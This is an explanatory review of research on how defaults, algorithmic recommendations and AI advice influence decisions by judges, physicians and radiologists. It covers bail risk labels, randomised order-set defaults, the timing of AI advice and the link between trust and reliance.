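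The 6.2 points therefore include the effect of the "high risk" label in the remaining 20% of cases:

*effect of the recommendation* = 6.2 − 0.20 × *effect of the label*

The label's effect was at most 8.1 points (6.5/0.80), assuming the label accounted for the whole 6.5-point gap before the law. The recommendation's own effect was therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, a relative increase of 30% to 40%. This range corrects the 40% found at the cut-off. It can't be subtracted from the 50% because that figure covers all low- and moderate-risk defendants.

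The 80% is a rough estimate, since it depends on the short period before the law, and the difference between 7.9 and 9.9 points was not statistically significant. Leaving sampling error aside, though, the same calculation gives a positive effect as long as judges had used the risk level in more than about half of earlier cases.

Albright also looked at the 7% of cases in which defendants were obviously low-risk, with a misdemeanour charge and no points on the checklist. A judge would learn almost nothing from a "low risk" label on such a defendant, so a new duty to consider it should hardly have mattered. Yet the share released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 66%. This is persuasive evidence that the recommendation did more than inform judges about risk.

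The same law made many other changes. For example, it required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for some minor offences, which could have changed the mix of defendants appearing before judges. Albright left those offences out of the analysis. Any other change could explain the result at the cut-off only if it affected defendants with 13 points but not those with 14.

### Less blame or a different reference point

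Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced judges' liability, meaning blame more than legal responsibility. In *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Albright says that after the law "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". McKay points out that only lenient mistakes are visible, because people can see when a released defendant commits a crime but can't know whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have committed one.

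Some anecdotal evidence supports this. Albright cites a report that New York judges often said in court they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail, contrary to his risk assessment, committed a deadly crime, and a prosecutor then faced calls for removal.

Loss aversion would produce the same pattern. Take the costs from the medical example and suppose that needless money bail costs a judge 1 point and a release that goes wrong costs 3. The judge then releases defendants whose risk of misconduct is 25% or less. If a recommendation to release halves the blame for a release that goes wrong, its cost falls to 1.5 points and the threshold rises to

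1 / (1 + 1.5) = 40%.

Suppose instead that blame stays the same, but the recommendation makes release the reference point and losses count double. Needless money bail now costs 2 points, and the threshold is

2 / (2 + 3) = 40%.

Both judges would make the same decision in every case, so they are indistinguishable in the Kentucky data. McLaughlin and Spiess's model has the same problem. They justify the extra costs *Δ_I* and *Δ_II* by fear of audits and lawsuits, then show that loss aversion leads to the same formula.

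Loss aversion does make one more specific prediction. If losses count *λ* times as much as gains, the extra costs have to be

*Δ_I = (λ − 1)c_I* and *Δ_II = (λ − 1)c_II*,

so both kinds of error against the recommendation grow by the same factor. Blame does not have to work like this. Since nobody sees a needless detention, a judge who fears only blame should feel little extra cost after ignoring a recommendation to release. An experiment could test this by giving recommendations in both directions and varying whether anyone finds out who made the decision. Kentucky's recommendation went in only one direction.

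Implied endorsement is another possible explanation. Judges could infer from the law how much risk the legislature considered acceptable, and some may have deferred to the legislature without fearing blame or feeling a loss. Overrides also took slightly more effort because judges had to give a reason. Albright's tests separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction, but they do not separate the effects of effort, endorsement and reference dependence.

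### Judges who often overrode their algorithm

Judges elsewhere often depart from recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. An algorithm recommended release or detention, and judges could override it for any reason. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

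The judges overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain, which is hard to reconcile with a strong pull towards every recommendation. It also conflicts with a simple explanation based on blame, under which judges would be most reluctant to release someone the algorithm recommended detaining. But the law directed these judges to release most defendants, and they released 83%. They may have felt some reluctance at each override but disagreed with the recommendations often enough to override more than half of them.

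The release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the algorithm switched from recommending release to recommending detention. This drop is a better measure of the recommendation's influence, but it may still be an overestimate, because the risk score shown to judges rose from 5 to 6, the maximum, at the same point. Albright could subtract the effect of a changing label using Kentucky's data, but the two effects can't be separated here.

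Angelova and colleagues also asked whether the overrides improved decisions, comparing each judge's record with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Nobody can observe how detained defendants would have behaved, so the researchers estimated this from the records of more lenient judges, which they could do because cases reached judges almost at random.

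For 90% of judges, overriding the algorithm led to more missed court dates and new arrests than following it would have. Across all judges, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, a relative increase of 15%. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The 10% of judges who did better than the algorithm apparently made better use of information it did not have.

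These results weaken the case that over-compliance is harmful. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the professional weighs private information correctly, so any extra pull towards the recommendation leads them to underuse that information. But if a judge's private information is mostly noise, the same pull prevents mistakes. Recommendation dependence would then have helped most of the judges in this city and led the best ones to make worse decisions.

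The weaker judges detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Angelova and colleagues treat this as an overreaction to a vivid event. Albright suggests that it could also reflect fear of blame, because such a crime draws public attention to lenient judges.

### Physicians who were offered more alternatives

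Doctors' attachment to an existing plan is also less predictable than a well-known older study suggested. *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives* (Redelmeier and Shafir, 1995) reports a mailed survey of family physicians in Ontario, 287 of whom replied. The survey described a patient with hip osteoarthritis who was about to see a surgeon. Some physicians could add one new drug to this plan, and others could add either of two.

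Offering a second drug made physicians less likely to prescribe any. Redelmeier and Shafir concluded that the difficulty of choosing between the drugs had led some physicians to prescribe neither. This implies that software should offer physicians few alternatives, because a longer list could make them more likely to stay with the status quo.

Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, found the opposite. They randomly assigned 402 American physicians to see either one alternative to an existing plan or at least two. Each physician considered an updated version of the hip case and a second case, in which a patient with back pain had asked for more oxycodone, an opioid. When the physician began to order oxycodone, an alert suggested one or more anti-inflammatory drugs instead.

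| Case | Chose an alternative when offered one | Chose an alternative when offered two or more |
|---|---|---|
| Hip pain | 57.5% | 67.8% |
| Back pain | 30.5% | 56.4% |
| Both | 44.0% | 62.1% |

The sources disagree about the 1995 percentages. Collins (2025), in *More options, more action*, quotes the original abstract, in which 72% of physicians prescribed a drug when offered one and 53% when offered two. Altinger and colleagues, who include Collins, give 47% and 28% instead. Subtracting the abstract's figures from 100 gives the same two numbers in reverse order, so one account may have confused physicians who prescribed with those who did not. The drop is 19 points in both accounts.

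In an earlier replication, reported in *Human decision-making in medicine*, Roswarski gave the hip case to physicians as part of a survey of 190, and they were about equally likely to prescribe a new drug whether they were offered one or two. Across the three studies, one found a fall, one no difference and one a rise, so there is little basis for a general rule that more options keep doctors on the existing plan.

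Careless answers could explain some of the rise in 2025. A physician clicking at random between one alternative and one other option would choose the alternative 50% of the time. Adding more alternatives would raise that share to 67% with two, 75% with three and 80% with four. In the back pain case, however, the shares were 55% with two alternatives, 59% with three and 55% with four, although each of these groups had fewer than 70 physicians.

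There are other reasons for caution. The decisions were hypothetical, and the data company removed 49 physicians after randomisation for answering too quickly or failing attention checks. Women made up 58% of the group offered one alternative but only 41% of the other group, a large gap for a randomised trial of this size.

Altinger and colleagues describe their result as no evidence of status quo bias when physicians have several alternatives, but their 2025 trial could not test whether the bias existed. Samuelson and Zeckhauser measured it by comparing a choice that had a status quo with the same choice without one. Every physician in the 2025 trial had an existing plan, so the trial could show only whether extra alternatives strengthened the attachment to it. About 70% of physicians kept the opioid when the alert offered one alternative. Some may have thought the opioid was the better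 drug, and others may have been reluctant to change an order they had already begun.

Altinger and colleagues suggest that physicians may have sorted the options into anti-inflammatory drugs and everything else, and taken a list of mostly anti-inflammatories as an implicit recommendation. If so, the effect of that implied recommendation outweighed any difficulty in choosing from a longer list.

The back pain case also raises a problem for any theory of reference dependence, because the reference point is not always obvious. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that it is the recommended option. For a physician who has already started to order oxycodone, it could just as well be the oxycodone, and following the alert would then mean accepting a loss. Both assumptions predict that doctors will tend to keep a recommended option that is already entered in a pre-ticked order set, but they predict opposite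 effects for an ordinary alert.

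## How much compliance comes from the default and how much from trust

Suppose a hospital buys a program that recommends 12 tablets after a hernia repair and enters 12 in the quantity box. Surgeons sign for 12 in 80% of cases. That figure combines three kinds of case, so it does not measure how often surgeons trust the program. In some cases, the surgeon would have prescribed 12 without any software. In others, the surgeon had planned a different quantity but changed their mind after seeing the recommendation. In the rest, the surgeon still preferred another quantity, or never thought about it, and signed for 12 because it was already there.

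To find out how common each kind is, the hospital has to show surgeons different versions of the screen and compare what they prescribe.

### Four versions of one screen

Suppose the software picks one of four versions at random for each prescription, with these invented results:

| Version | What the surgeon sees | Share prescribing 12 |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | A blank box | 40% |
| Advice displayed | A blank box with "12 tablets recommended" beside it | 55% |
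| Advice pre-selected | The same text, with 12 already in the box | 80% |
| Known random draw | 12 already in the box, with a note that a computer picked it at random | 52% |

The compliance rate of 80% then splits into

80 = 40 + 15 + 25.

Without the recommendation, surgeons would have prescribed 12 in 40% of cases. Displaying the recommendation raises this to 55%, and entering it in the box raises it to 80%. On these numbers, the default has a larger effect (25 points) than the advice (15 points).

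Trust in the program's accuracy explains only part of the 15 points. Some surgeons may believe that the program has judged this patient correctly, while others may assume that the hospital had good reasons for buying it. Others may fear blame or feel a loss if they depart from a written recommendation and the patient does badly. The card game in Bonn varied only the setter's motives. To isolate trust in accuracy, an experimenter could instead tell some surgeons that the program is usually right and others that it is often wrong.

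The 25 points combine effort, reference dependence and any extra endorsement that surgeons infer from the hospital entering the number for them. A number that a computer picked at random is not a recommendation from anyone, but it still raises the share prescribing 12 from 40% to 52%. Those 12 points must therefore come from effort and reference dependence. To separate these two, the hospital would have to vary the effort needed to change the number.

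Subtracting the random number's 12-point effect from the advice's 25-point effect leaves 13 points for the extra endorsement. But the random number could have changed more prescriptions, since 60% of surgeons would otherwise have prescribed something else, compared with 45% of those who saw the advice. It shifted a fifth of that 60% (12/60). If the advice also shifted a fifth of its 45% simply by being the default, that would account for 9 points and leave 16 for endorsement. The split therefore depends on whether a default shifts a fixed number of people or a fixed share of those who disagree with it.

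The random draw also has weaknesses. Surgeons who don't read the note may take the number as advice, and those who do may conclude that the hospital thinks any of the usual quantities is fine and stop looking for a better one.

Researchers have made some of these comparisons separately. In the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, displaying a single recommendation raised the share of decisions that matched the AI's plan from 8% to 27%, so about 19 points came from the advice. In the later painkiller trial at UCSF, pre-ticking the drug added 7 points to the effect of requiring an answer.

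A study at University College London Hospitals comes close to using a random default. The Health Research Authority's *PROSPECTOR-Critical Care* describes a prompt about magnesium, which intensive care staff often give to prevent abnormal heart rhythms, despite a lack of good evidence for the practice. Clinicians who are unsure whether a patient needs it can let the computer decide at random, and those with a preference can override the prompt. Clinicians know that the choice is random, so they can't mistake it for advice. But those who accept the draw have already said that they are unsure, so the rate at which they follow it would overstate how much a random default influences clinicians in general.

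### What simpler comparisons rule out

Most researchers have used simpler methods. One is to reverse a default, as the hospital in Hershey did with the platelet count. The reversal rules out a gradual trend. It also makes lasting persuasion unlikely, because doctors who had come to see the test as useful would have kept ordering it. But they could still have read the tick as advice while it was there, so the reversal can't separate the effect of endorsement from those of effort and reference dependence.

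Another method is to randomise the default's value, as Montoy's team did with opioid quantities in California. Randomising the timing guards against bias from prescribing trends and differences between patients. Doctors also had little reason to trust the number as accurate for a particular patient, since the software entered the same one for every patient in a given month. But unless someone tells doctors that the number was chosen at random, they can still take it as the hospital's view of how much to prescribe.

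Researchers can also study the effect of adding a recommendation to a prediction that is already available, as Albright did in Kentucky. This separates the recommendation's effect from the prediction's, but it doesn't distinguish between the ways the recommendation influences decisions.

A fourth method is to change the default without announcing the new value, as the University of Michigan did for its tonsillectomy patients. Neither teaching nor an instruction to prescribe less can then explain the result. Withholding the value also limits the *Hawthorne effect*, in which people behave differently because they know someone is studying them.

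*Awareness with paralysis and symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder* is the protocol for an emergency department trial that uses nudges to steer doctors from one muscle-paralysing drug to another. To limit a Hawthorne effect, the trial keeps clinicians unaware of the study during the control phase. This is only a partial safeguard, because if clinicians learn of the study once the nudges begin, any Hawthorne effect will occur only in the nudge phase and make the nudges look stronger than they are.

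Strong designs are still uncommon. Raban and colleagues judged only one of the 18 hospital studies in their review to have a low risk of bias.

### Trials that randomise a default to test a treatment

Some researchers now randomise defaults for a different purpose, to find out which of two accepted treatments works better. *Decision architecture randomisation* (Flory, Ancker and colleagues, 2024) sets out the design, usually called a decision architecture randomised trial (DART). "Decision architecture" means the features of software that influence choices, such as the order of a list or which box starts ticked.

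The software pre-ticks treatment A for some patients and treatment B for others, at random. Clinicians remain free to change the order. The researchers then compare the two groups' outcomes using the hospital's ordinary records. Because some patients in each group get the other treatment, the raw difference understates the treatment's effect, so the researchers scale it up:

*effect of treatment* = difference in outcomes / difference in the share who got treatment A

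In *Decision Architecture Randomization Trials*, Flory, a physician at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, gives an invented example with two kinds of insulin. When the order set starts with insulin A ticked, 75% of patients get A and 25% get B. When it starts with B ticked, the shares are reversed. Suppose 50% of patients on A have a certain outcome, compared with 10% of patients on B. The rates in the two groups are then

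- A ticked: 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 10% = 40%
- B ticked: 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%

The groups' outcomes differ by 20 points, and the share of patients who got A differs by 50 percentage points. Dividing 20 by 0.5 gives 40 points, the true difference between the insulins. Statisticians call the random tick an *instrumental variable*, meaning something that changes which treatment people get and affects the outcome in no other way.

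The calculation also measures the default's effect. Flory sorts cases by whether the doctor and patient prefer A, prefer B or have no preference, and the ticked box decides the treatment only when they have no preference. In the insulin example, 25% of patients get A even when B is ticked, so A must be the preferred option in those cases. B is preferred in another 25%, and the remaining 50% get whichever is ticked. Clinicians choose the ticked option 75% of the time whether it is A or B, but the default accounts for only 50 of those 75 percentage points.

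*Addressing 'hard-to-fund' research questions in bowel research* (Chapman, Bisset and colleagues, 2026) measures a nudge's strength by how rarely people override it. This rate can mislead on its own. If insulin A were pre-ticked and 95% of doctors already preferred it, they would rarely untick it, however little the default influenced them. Researchers also need the override rate from a group given the opposite default, which a DART provides.

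Few results are available so far. The main trial under way is testing gabapentin, a drug for nerve pain, in patients having a mastectomy at Memorial Sloan Kettering. Surgical teams often give it to reduce the need for opioids, but the evidence that this works is limited. *Testing the Effects of Removing Gabapentin from Standard Pre-Surgical Orders*, the National Cancer Institute's record of the trial, describes two groups, one whose order set has gabapentin selected by default and one whose order set does not. The main outcome is whether patients need an unusually large amount of opioids straight after surgery.

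Chapman and colleagues report that the trial had enrolled over 450 patients, with a nudge strength of over 80%. By their definition, that should mean clinicians overrode the assigned order set for fewer than one patient in five. If overrides were equally common in both groups, about 80% of one group and 20% of the other would get gabapentin. This difference of 60 percentage points is about the size of the telemetry effect.

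Chapman and colleagues write that the nudge removes gabapentin from the template, while the National Cancer Institute says it removes only the drug's default selection. If the drug is no longer listed, as with starch in Bristol, the 80% may partly reflect that adding it takes more effort than ticking a box.

*Bedtime sliding scale insulin is unnecessary for hospitalized patients* by Flory, Vertosick and colleagues (2025) reports an even larger effect. Hospitals often give patients fast-acting insulin at bedtime when their blood sugar is moderately high. A new order set reserved it by default for readings of 300 mg/dL or more. Over two months, about half of the clinicians got the new version, and 458 patients had an insulin order. Use of this less aggressive schedule was 91% higher with the new order set (interval 87% to 95%). The 91% is almost certainly a difference in percentage points,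 because 458 patients are far too few to estimate a relative increase so precisely.

The hospital assigned clinicians to the new order set arbitrarily, not at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The result for patients is also unclear. Flory and colleagues report that average morning blood sugar fell by 16 mg/dL, but their confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 16, with a midpoint of about 9, so one of these numbers is probably a misprint. Either way, they found no sign that giving less insulin at bedtime raised blood sugar by morning.

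Changes to order sets don't always work as planned. *Order Set Design and "Nudges" to Change Care in Diabetes*, by Flory, Ancker and colleagues (2024), describes three changes at one hospital. Pre-ticking diabetes orders for patients having bowel surgery increased blood sugar checks and insulin use, and a new order set increased use of the insulin plan it promoted. But use of long-acting insulin fell after the hospital added a button that made it easier to order.

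A DART still works if the nudge backfires with all doctors, because the arithmetic is valid in either direction. If the nudge moves some doctors toward the suggested option and others away from it, the opposing effects partly cancel out, and the formula no longer gives the effect of the treatment on any clear group of patients.

Weak defaults also mean that these trials need more patients. In the insulin example, the tick halves the difference the researchers can observe, so they need about four times as many patients to detect it. Researchers therefore have good reason to choose strong defaults. They also choose treatments that doctors regard as interchangeable, for which defaults should be strongest under the override rule. A strength of 80% for gabapentin is thus a poor guide to how often doctors would accept a pre-ticked order that they had reason to question.

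These trials measure how far a default shifts decisions but not why. Clinicians often can't tell that the tick is random, so they may take it as advice. Telling them it is random would turn the trial into the known random draw, but it might also weaken the nudge the trial depends on.

### AI advice before or after a first answer

Researchers can also compare people who see advice from the start with people who have to answer first. In *Who Goes First?*, an early experiment of this kind, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars to check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight gave provisional answers, then saw the output and could revise them.

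Radiologists who saw the AI's answers first matched them in 91% of their final answers, and those who answered first matched them in 89%. The form started with "No" selected for every finding in both groups, and the AI flagged only 11% of the possible findings as present, so even a radiologist who left the whole form untouched would have agreed with the AI 89% of the time.

The flagged findings are more informative because accepting one meant changing "No" to "Yes". Radiologists who saw the AI first accepted 71% of them, while those who answered first accepted 65%. The evidence for this gap is weak because there were so few participants (*p* = 0.07, one-sided).

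The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, and 47 of these changes added a finding that the AI had flagged. Without those additions, they would have accepted about 61% of the flagged findings. Very roughly, then, radiologists would have reported 61% of the flagged findings without help, seeing the AI's output afterwards added 4 points, and seeing it from the start added 10.

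Fogliato and colleagues also looked at how radiologists' reports changed at the 60% confidence cut-off, where the AI began to flag findings. Among radiologists who saw the AI first, the chance of reporting a finding jumped by 24 percentage points at the cut-off. It jumped by 11 points among those who answered first, even though they gave nearly all their answers before seeing any flags. Most of that smaller jump probably reflects chance or differences between the X-rays. Subtracting it leaves about 13 points attributable to the flag.

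The order mattered mainly for findings that did not need urgent care. Radiologists accepted 76% of the AI's flags for these findings when they saw its output first and 65% when they answered first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but the result fits the order-set experiment by Ansher and colleagues, in which residents also seemed more willing to override the software when the stakes were high.

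Asking for a provisional answer makes that answer the default in place of the AI's recommendation. Once the radiologists had filled in the form, changing an answer meant reopening a decision they had already made, so the small number of revisions is not clear evidence that they distrusted the AI.

### Less evidence needed, with the same accuracy

Advice can change how people decide without changing how often they are right. Benk and Miller (2026) studied this in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* using *signal detection theory*, which divides a yes-or-no judgement into two parts. *Sensitivity* is how well someone tells real cases from false ones, and the *criterion* is how much evidence they need before they say yes. Two radiologists with equal sensitivity can have different criteria if one reports a tumour on seeing a faint shadow and the other waits for a clear one.

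Both parts can be calculated from the hit rate *H*, the share of real cases in which the person says yes, and the false alarm rate *F*, the share of other cases in which the person says yes:

*sensitivity* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

*criterion* = −½ × [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

*Z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. Suppose the cautious radiologist detects 50% of tumours and raises a false alarm for 16% of healthy patients, while the other detects 84% and raises a false alarm for 50%. Both have a sensitivity of 1, but their criteria are 0.5 and −0.5. If half of the patients have tumours, both radiologists are right 67% of the time, but the cautious one misses more tumours and raises fewer false alarms.

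Benk and Miller gave 290 people in the UK puzzles of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some worked alone, and others saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The recommendations came by themselves, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. Another group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation.

The baseline criterion was 1.16, so people were reluctant to say that a theme was present. Recommendations lowered it by between 0.19 and 0.34, depending on the version. The tools without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which was not significant. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ detectably between the groups, so testing this AI only for accuracy would have missed the effect of the recommendations.

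No answer was preselected, so a default can't explain the change. It resembles the shift in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, in which a recommendation moves the threshold at which a professional acts. But trust in the AI's accuracy could also produce it. Someone who believes the AI should need less evidence of their own after it says a theme is present, and more after it says none is. Benk and Miller report the criterion for both kinds of recommendation combined, so it could fall because the AI said "present" more often, or because people found that answer more persuasive.

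The paper concludes that expertise gives no protection, because people who knew more about the task lowered their criterion just as much as those who knew less. But the participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so this is weak evidence about doctors or judges. Each person solved only 20 puzzles, which makes individual hit and false alarm rates imprecise.

### How well stated trust predicts reliance

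A more direct approach is to ask people how much they trust a tool and see whether those who trust it more also follow it more. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people check eight factual claims with an AI that judged each one true or false. For each claim, participants could use the AI's verdict or call for more research. Their stated trust had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they used the verdict. Squaring this gives

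*R*² = 0.425² = 0.18,

which means that differences in trust accounted for 18% of the variation between people in how often they followed the AI.

It would be a mistake to attribute the other 82% to defaults, because this experiment had none. Participants knew different amounts about the claims and read different amounts of the evidence. Chance also matters when each person makes only eight decisions, and a short questionnaire can't measure trust exactly. Such noise weakens a correlation:

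*observed correlation* = *true correlation* × √(*reliability of trust measure* × *reliability of behaviour measure*)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in a measure that is not noise. If it were 0.8 for the questionnaire and 0.5 for the eight decisions, the true correlation would be 0.67, and trust would account for 45% of the variation instead of 18%.

The 18% may not be the effect of trust, either. Participants rated their trust after the task, so some may have reported trusting the AI because they had just used it.

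*R*² also describes differences between people, not the overall level of compliance. If every doctor in a hospital trusted a program equally and followed it for that reason, *R*² would be zero even though trust explained all of their compliance.

Prior agreement is a further complication, since people who already share the AI's opinion will appear to follow it whether or not they trust it. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) asked 385 people in the UK what someone with certain symptoms should do, showed them AI advice and asked again. To exclude prior agreement, they counted only people whose first answer differed from the advice, and recorded whether those people switched.

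Trust in the specific advice correlated with switching at 0.35, accounting for about 12% of the variation. Scores on two general questionnaires about trust in technology correlated more weakly, at 0.24 and 0.07, accounting for about 6% and 0.5%. A low *R*² may therefore mean only that researchers asked about the wrong kind of trust.

Professionals may rely on advice even less consistently. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to classify 24 skin lesions as benign or malignant, before and after seeing AI advice. Trust explained 5.8% of the variation in how much they relied on the advice.

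Dermatologists corrected a wrong first answer in 139 of the 1,384 cases (10%) where the AI was right, and gave up a correct one in 82 of the 569 cases (14%) where the AI was wrong. The net gain was 57 correct answers out of 5,352, which matches the one-point improvement in accuracy that Küper and colleagues report. Like the veterinary radiologists, these doctors had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, so their reluctance to switch may not reflect their opinion of the AI.

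### A trial of a risk flag with and without nudges

A large American trial called mPROVEN is testing how much nudges add to a prediction. Gellad, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*. A machine-learning model scores patients each week on their risk of an opioid overdose in the next three months. The researchers randomly assigned 181 primary care practices in the UPMC health system, based in Pennsylvania, to three groups:

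- usual care, in which clinicians see nothing about the score
- a flag beside the patient's record when the risk is high, which does not interrupt the clinician
- the same flag with added nudges

One nudge is an alert to prescribe naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses. The others prompt clinicians to write a reason when they start a patient on an opioid, prescribe a high dose, or combine an opioid with a benzodiazepine, a sedative that makes an overdose more likely. After four months, patients get one point each for having naloxone, not being on a high opioid dose, and not combining an opioid with a benzodiazepine.

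Comparing the flag with usual care isolates the effect of the prediction. Clinicians in the nudge and flag-only groups have the same information about risk, so comparing these groups isolates what the nudges add. Kentucky's law allowed a similar comparison, but mPROVEN has the advantage of random assignment.

The naloxone alert combines a default with a warning. Gellad and colleagues call it an active choice, but it opens with the order already selected. Clicking "Accept" without changing anything prescribes naloxone, as with an opt-out order, while clicking "Dismiss" prescribes nothing, as with an ordinary warning. The alert also attracts attention that the flag may not, so a higher naloxone rate could come from clinicians noticing the risk for the first time. The separate results for naloxone and opioid prescribing should give some indication of whether the alert or the written reasons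 made the difference.

The trial may also be too small to measure what the nudges add to the flag. Gellad and colleagues planned it on the assumption that 12% of patients would have naloxone under usual care, 17.3% with the flag and 20.7% with the nudges. The main analysis covers 798 patients, or about 266 per group. At that size, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is nearly 7 percentage points, about twice the 3.4 points they expect the nudges to add. They designed the trial mainly to compare the nudges with usual care. They expect results by mid-2027.

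### What each study isolates

| Study | Comparison | What it isolates | What remains mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | Platelet count ticked, then unticked | The default, apart from trends and lasting persuasion | Effort, endorsement, reference dependence |
| Montoy's opioid study | Random changes in the pre-filled quantity | The default, apart from trends and patient differences | Effort, endorsement, reference dependence |
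| Chua and colleagues | A lower default that nobody announced | The default, apart from teaching | Effort, endorsement, reference dependence |
| Albright | A recommendation added to a known risk level | The recommendation, apart from the prediction | Effort, endorsement, blame, reference dependence |
| Sivaraman and colleagues | AI plan displayed or not | Advice, apart from prior agreement | Trust in accuracy, endorsement, reference dependence |
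| Chapman and colleagues | Gabapentin in the default orders or not | The default's strength, apart from prior preference | Effort, endorsement, reference dependence |
| Fogliato and colleagues | AI shown before or after a first answer | The timing of advice | Trust in accuracy, endorsement, attachment to the first answer |
| Benk and Miller | Recommendation displayed or not | The evidence people need, apart from their skill | Trust in accuracy, endorsement, reference dependence |
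| Kopka and colleagues | Stated trust and switching | The link with trust, apart from prior agreement | Whether trust causes switching or follows from it |
| Gellad and colleagues | Risk flag with or without nudges | The nudges, apart from the prediction | Attention, the pre-selected order, written reasons |

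## Choosing what to pre-select, and what happens when the default is wrong

A hospital's choice of default depends partly on what happens when the default is wrong. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2013), an independent state agency, analysed reports of errors linked to default values in electronic records. According to I Advance Senior Care's *EHR default values could lead to medication errors*, the agency's analysts started with 1,249 reports from June 2004 to February 2013, selected the 487 that contained the word "default", and confirmed that 324 of those concerned default values in the software.

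Of those 324 reports, 200 (62%) involved the wrong time, 71 (22%) the wrong dose, and 28 (9%) a function that stops orders automatically. Most of the errors (314) did no harm, and another six reports described unsafe conditions. Four patients suffered temporary harm. One received too much muscle relaxant because someone accepted the default dose, and another received an extra dose of morphine because the default time was too soon after the last one. The other two needed hospital admission or a longer stay.

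In 168 reports, the analysts could tell where the wrong value came from. In 128 of these, someone had failed to change the default. In 19, the software had overwritten what the user entered, and in 16 it had filled in fields that the user left blank. The overwritten entries are a separate problem from over-compliance, because those users had made a choice.

These counts can't show how often defaults cause harm. Rishi Agrawal, a pediatrician in Chicago, points out in Relias Media's *Default values in electronic health records pose patient safety and liability risks* that the analysts did not count the errors the same software prevented. The reports also depend on someone noticing a mistake and connecting it with a default. A surgeon who signs for 30 tablets when 12 would be enough is unlikely to report an error, so the figures probably leave out most over-prescribing of that kind.

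### Five missed doses

For one of the two patients who needed more hospital care, the doctor ordered desmopressin, a drug that reduces urine output, as a nasal spray twice a day. According to the report, quoted by Relias Media, the default order had a box already ticked that assigned the spray to respiratory therapists, who did not give that drug at this hospital. The nurses saw the note on the medication record, assumed the therapists were giving the spray, and did not give it themselves.

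The patient missed five doses, and their blood sodium kept rising, so the doctor asked a nurse whether the patient was getting the drug as ordered. Staff then checked the record and found the ticked box.

The doctor had chosen the right drug and schedule, but the order's default was wrong in a detail that few doctors would think to check. That default was wrong for every patient at that hospital who needed the spray. Someone maintaining the order could have fixed it once, but relying on overrides meant every doctor had to notice the error every time.

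The other patient's antibiotic order had a default stop time of 48 hours. Staff gave two doses, but nobody renewed the order. The patient went without antibiotics for the next two days and developed a temperature of 102.3°F (39.1°C). This default is harder to judge because an automatic stop also protects patients from drugs they no longer need, so a hospital has to weigh the patients the stop helps against those it harms.

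### When a ticked box does more good than harm

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to pre-tick the order box for a drug that prevents blood clots. In this invented example, the drug suits 90% of patients who have had hip surgery and 60% of patients on a general ward, and the rest are too likely to bleed. Doctors always leave the box alone when it is right for the patient, but when it is wrong they fail to change it 30% of the time, whether it started ticked or empty.

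Of every 1,000 hip patients, 900 need the drug and 100 should not have it. If the box starts ticked, 30 of the 100 get the drug anyway, and if it starts empty, 270 of the 900 go without. On the general ward, a ticked box leads to 120 wrong orders and an empty box to 180 missed ones. If both mistakes are equally bad, the hospital should tick the box for both groups, although this prevents far more errors among the hip patients.

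Now suppose that a wrong order costs 5 points, because bleeding can be fatal, and a missed order still costs 1. Ticking the box on the general ward now costs 600 points, compared with 180 for leaving it empty. For hip patients, ticking is still better, at 150 points against 270. In general, ticking the box costs less than leaving it empty if

*share of patients it suits* > *cost of a wrong order* / (*cost of a wrong order* + *cost of a missed order*).

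Pre-selecting an order is the better default when the probability that the order is needed exceeds a threshold. That threshold is 50% if a wrong order and a missed order are equally bad, and 83% if a wrong order is five times as bad. The rate at which clinicians fail to correct a wrong default doesn't change the threshold if it is the same for both kinds of mistake, but it does affect how much the choice of default matters.

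The hospital could also make doctors answer a question. Suppose they answer wrongly for 10% of patients, whether or not the drug suits them. The costs per 1,000 patients, leaving out the doctors' time, are then:

| Patients the drug suits | Cost of a wrong order | Box ticked | Box empty | Required answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 point | 30 | 270 | 100 |
| 90% | 5 points | 150 | 270 | 140 |
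| 60% | 1 point | 120 | 180 | 100 |
| 60% | 5 points | 600 | 180 | 260 |

Each design is best in at least one row, but an error rate of 10% may be too low for a required answer. In the later painkiller trial at UCSF, 18% of patients with a recorded contraindication had an order for the drug even though clinicians had to answer a question. If doctors answered wrongly for 18% of patients in this example, the required answer would not be best in any row.

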